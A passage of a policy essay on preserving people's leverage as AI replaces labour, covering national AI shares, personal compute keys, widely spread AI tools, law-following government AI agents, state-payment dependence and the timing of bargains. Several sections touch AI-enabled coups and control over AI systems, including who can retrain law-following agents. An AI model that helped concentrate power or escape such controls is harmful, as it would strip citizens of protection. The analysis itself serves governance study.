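Countries with no large AI companies will find it harder to get shares in them. The British MP Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, calls for a National AI Dividend Fund, but Britain cannot simply order American companies to hand over their shares. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models a country that pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI. In the model, foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital even if the fees remain a steady share of output. Such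 a country could tax the fees and use the money to buy shares, but its voting rights as a shareholder would then depend on foreign courts. Governments could also ask for shares in return for help. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose taking a 1–5% stake in each company that receives large public grants, computing power or contracts. This would raise much less money, but companies would have more reason to agree.

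### A key to computing power

The proposal that most resembles a strike comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper points out that a government can distribute wealth and later withhold it. It suggests that states also give each person a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. The chips themselves could stay in data centres. AI companies would have to rent computing power from the keyholders, who could refuse together if they wanted concessions.

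The key is the only enforcement mechanism the proposal mentions, and it would work only if the chips could not run without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that chips' built-in software report their location, and manufacturers might be able to add a lock in a similar way. But an agency would have to issue the keys and replace lost ones, so it could also make a duplicate key for any citizen who was withholding theirs.

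If the keys controlled 40% of a country's computing power and half of the keyholders refused to lease their share, the country would lose 20% of its computing power. This would hurt AI companies badly if they were already using every chip they had, but much less if they could rent computing power abroad. Over time they could also build data centres with unlocked chips, so the law would have to cover new and imported chips. The government would have to enforce it against companies whose taxes it might depend on. It would also want to exempt the army and police, where the power to refuse matters most.

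Keyholders would need savings or a strike fund, because anyone who lived on the rent from a key would lose that income as soon as they refused to lease it. They would also be easier to coerce than skilled workers, who can do a job badly on purpose. Forcing someone to activate a key might take a minute, and the chips would run just as well afterwards. The keys could give people real leverage in a country where courts protected keyholders from threats, but very little where the police could demand the keys.

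### Spreading AI and keeping people useful

Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful for as long as possible. Their plan in *The Intelligence Curse* begins with technical defences against misuse of AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and rewriting insecure software. They fear that a disaster, or the threat of one, would otherwise lead governments to give a few people control of AI.

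They then want to spread AI widely, starting with tools that make people better at their jobs instead of replacing them. A heating engineer, for instance, might adapt a model using twenty years of notes on the boilers in one town. Larger companies would need the engineer because they didn't have those notes. But data is harder to withhold than labour, because the engineer cannot take back notes that a company has already copied. Drago and Laine therefore warn against deals in which people give up their data cheaply and for good. The engineer would also be safer with a model that runs on a local computer, because a company that rents out its model can raise the price or end the service.

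In the longer run, Drago and Laine expect people to own AI agents that reflect their individual judgement and taste. The agents would earn income for their owners, and the state would tax the owners, so it would still need ordinary people's money. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or serving as company directors. People's leverage would depend on how much their agents differed. If millions of people had agents based on similar models, a customer could easily replace any one agent.

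Drago and Laine admit that such tools cannot keep people competitive forever, but hope to gain at least a few years. In 2025 they calculated from METR's trend that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. Progress has been faster since then, so there may be less time than they expected. They also want campaign-finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and constitutional duties to meet people's basic needs, because people will need stronger political rights as their economic value falls.

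Spreading AI this widely could also spread the ability to do harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they are very good at virology or hacking. Drago and Laine's plan therefore depends on the defences improving quickly enough. If they don't, a few companies and governments will probably keep the most capable models, and everyone else's agents will have to compete with those models.

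### Machines that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents working for a government be designed to serve their superiors only within the law, and to refuse orders that break important parts of constitutional or criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law already treats human agents in roughly this way. An accountant who commits fraud on a client's instructions, for example, is still guilty of fraud. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any official power.

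This replaces human refusal instead of preserving it. Citizens would have nothing to withhold, and anyone who could retrain or replace the machines could remove the protection. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and give anyone facing legal action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The ban would preserve some human refusal, since the government would still need people to use force at home.

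Machines might follow the law more reliably than people. American soldiers massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and a law-following machine should have refused to take part. But people sometimes do good by breaking the law. On the night of 9 November 1989, the East German border officer Harald Jäger opened a crossing in the Berlin Wall without permission because the crowd was growing and his superiors gave him no useful orders. A machine that followed East German law would probably have kept the gate shut. A ruler who controls the legislature can also make an abuse legal before ordering it.

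Even in a democracy, it may be unclear at first whether an order is legal. In 2025 American judges disagreed for weeks about whether President Trump could send National Guard troops to Portland, Oregon. A machine would have had to obey or refuse before the courts decided. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two further problems. Many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine, and some acts that are harmless when one person does them could be harmful if billions of agents did them. *Superintelligence Strategy* would deal with the problem of intent by forbidding the act itself, whatever the AI's state of mind. That rule would work better for the clearest abuses, such as shooting peaceful demonstrators, than for a dispute over emergency powers.

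### When people depend on the state

Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could give the state leverage over its citizens. This objection applies most to dividends and public funds, because people who lived on them would have to worry about offending whoever controlled the payments. During Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, the ruling party set up stalls near polling stations where people could scan the identity cards they used to get food and cash bonuses. Someone who relied on the food might have been afraid to vote for the opposition, even without proof that officials knew how people voted.

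Venezuelan officials could largely decide who received help. Alaska has to pay every eligible resident the same amount, so its government can't quietly punish a critic by stopping that person's dividend. It can still reduce everyone's dividend, but that angers many voters at once. Universal payments under clear rules therefore answer part of the warning, as long as people can still vote and sue.

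Giving people their own accounts offers somewhat more protection, because the government has to confiscate property instead of just ending a payment. But in 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion, and two years later Hungary's government pressed most savers to hand theirs over.

The warning is a good reason to design payments carefully, but not to refuse them. If wages disappeared, people without payments would depend on the owners of AI or on charity, and would gain no leverage. The computing keys and Drago and Laine's plan address the warning better in principle, because a government that cut people off would lose something it needed, though it might later find a way to manage without them.

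### Winning rights in time

People have to get these rights from governments and owners, who will have less reason to grant them as people become less useful. Suppose people can extract 60 a year from a ruler now, and automation reduces this by 10 each year until it reaches zero. A ruler who expected to pay those amounts might agree instead to a smaller, permanent yearly payment with the same total value. In the table, a payment is worth 90% as much as the same payment made a year earlier.

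| Year of the agreement | What people can extract that year | Permanent yearly payment worth the same in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.0 |

By the fourth year, people can extract half as much as they could at first, but the permanent payment they could win has fallen by more than two-thirds. Even that smaller payment is permanent only if the ruler cannot cancel it later, which is the commitment problem again.

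Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would increase support as unemployment rises. At around 5% unemployment, it would make more people eligible for existing capital accounts and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies, which they currently cannot. It would save basic income, public wealth funds and other ways of sharing company ownership for when unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. This timing is reasonable if the aim is to replace lost wages, but it would be a risky way to preserve leverage, because people would be asking for the largest concessions when they had the least to withhold.

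Acting early has risks too. People might fight for shares in AI companies and then find that competition had made the shares nearly worthless. Amodei similarly warns that safety rules may lead companies to spend most of their effort on requirements that turn out not to matter. But some protections have to exist before anyone knows exactly how the danger will arise. Forethought argues that safeguards against AI-enabled coups must be ready by the time AI can help stage one. It also suggests that powerful people may support these safeguards now, while none of them can be sure who would benefit from a coup.

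Alaska Natives won a lasting settlement during a short period when others urgently needed their agreement. Oil companies found an enormous field on Alaska's northern coast in 1968 and wanted to build a pipeline across land that Native communities claimed. In 1970 a court blocked work on part of the route after several villages sued. Congress settled the claims in December 1971 by giving Alaska Natives 44 million acres and $962.5 million in exchange for their claims to the rest of the state. New corporations took ownership of the land, and Native people received shares in them that they could vote but not sell for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban on sales indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders chose to lift it.

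The pipeline opened in 1977, and the corporations still own most of the land. This is good evidence that people can keep property after losing the leverage that won it, at least where the courts protect owners and the government obeys the courts. The Cherokee won in court in 1832 but lost their land anyway. The Alaskan settlement did little for later generations, however. Children born after 18 December 1971 received shares only if they inherited them, were given them, or belonged to a family whose corporation later voted to include them.
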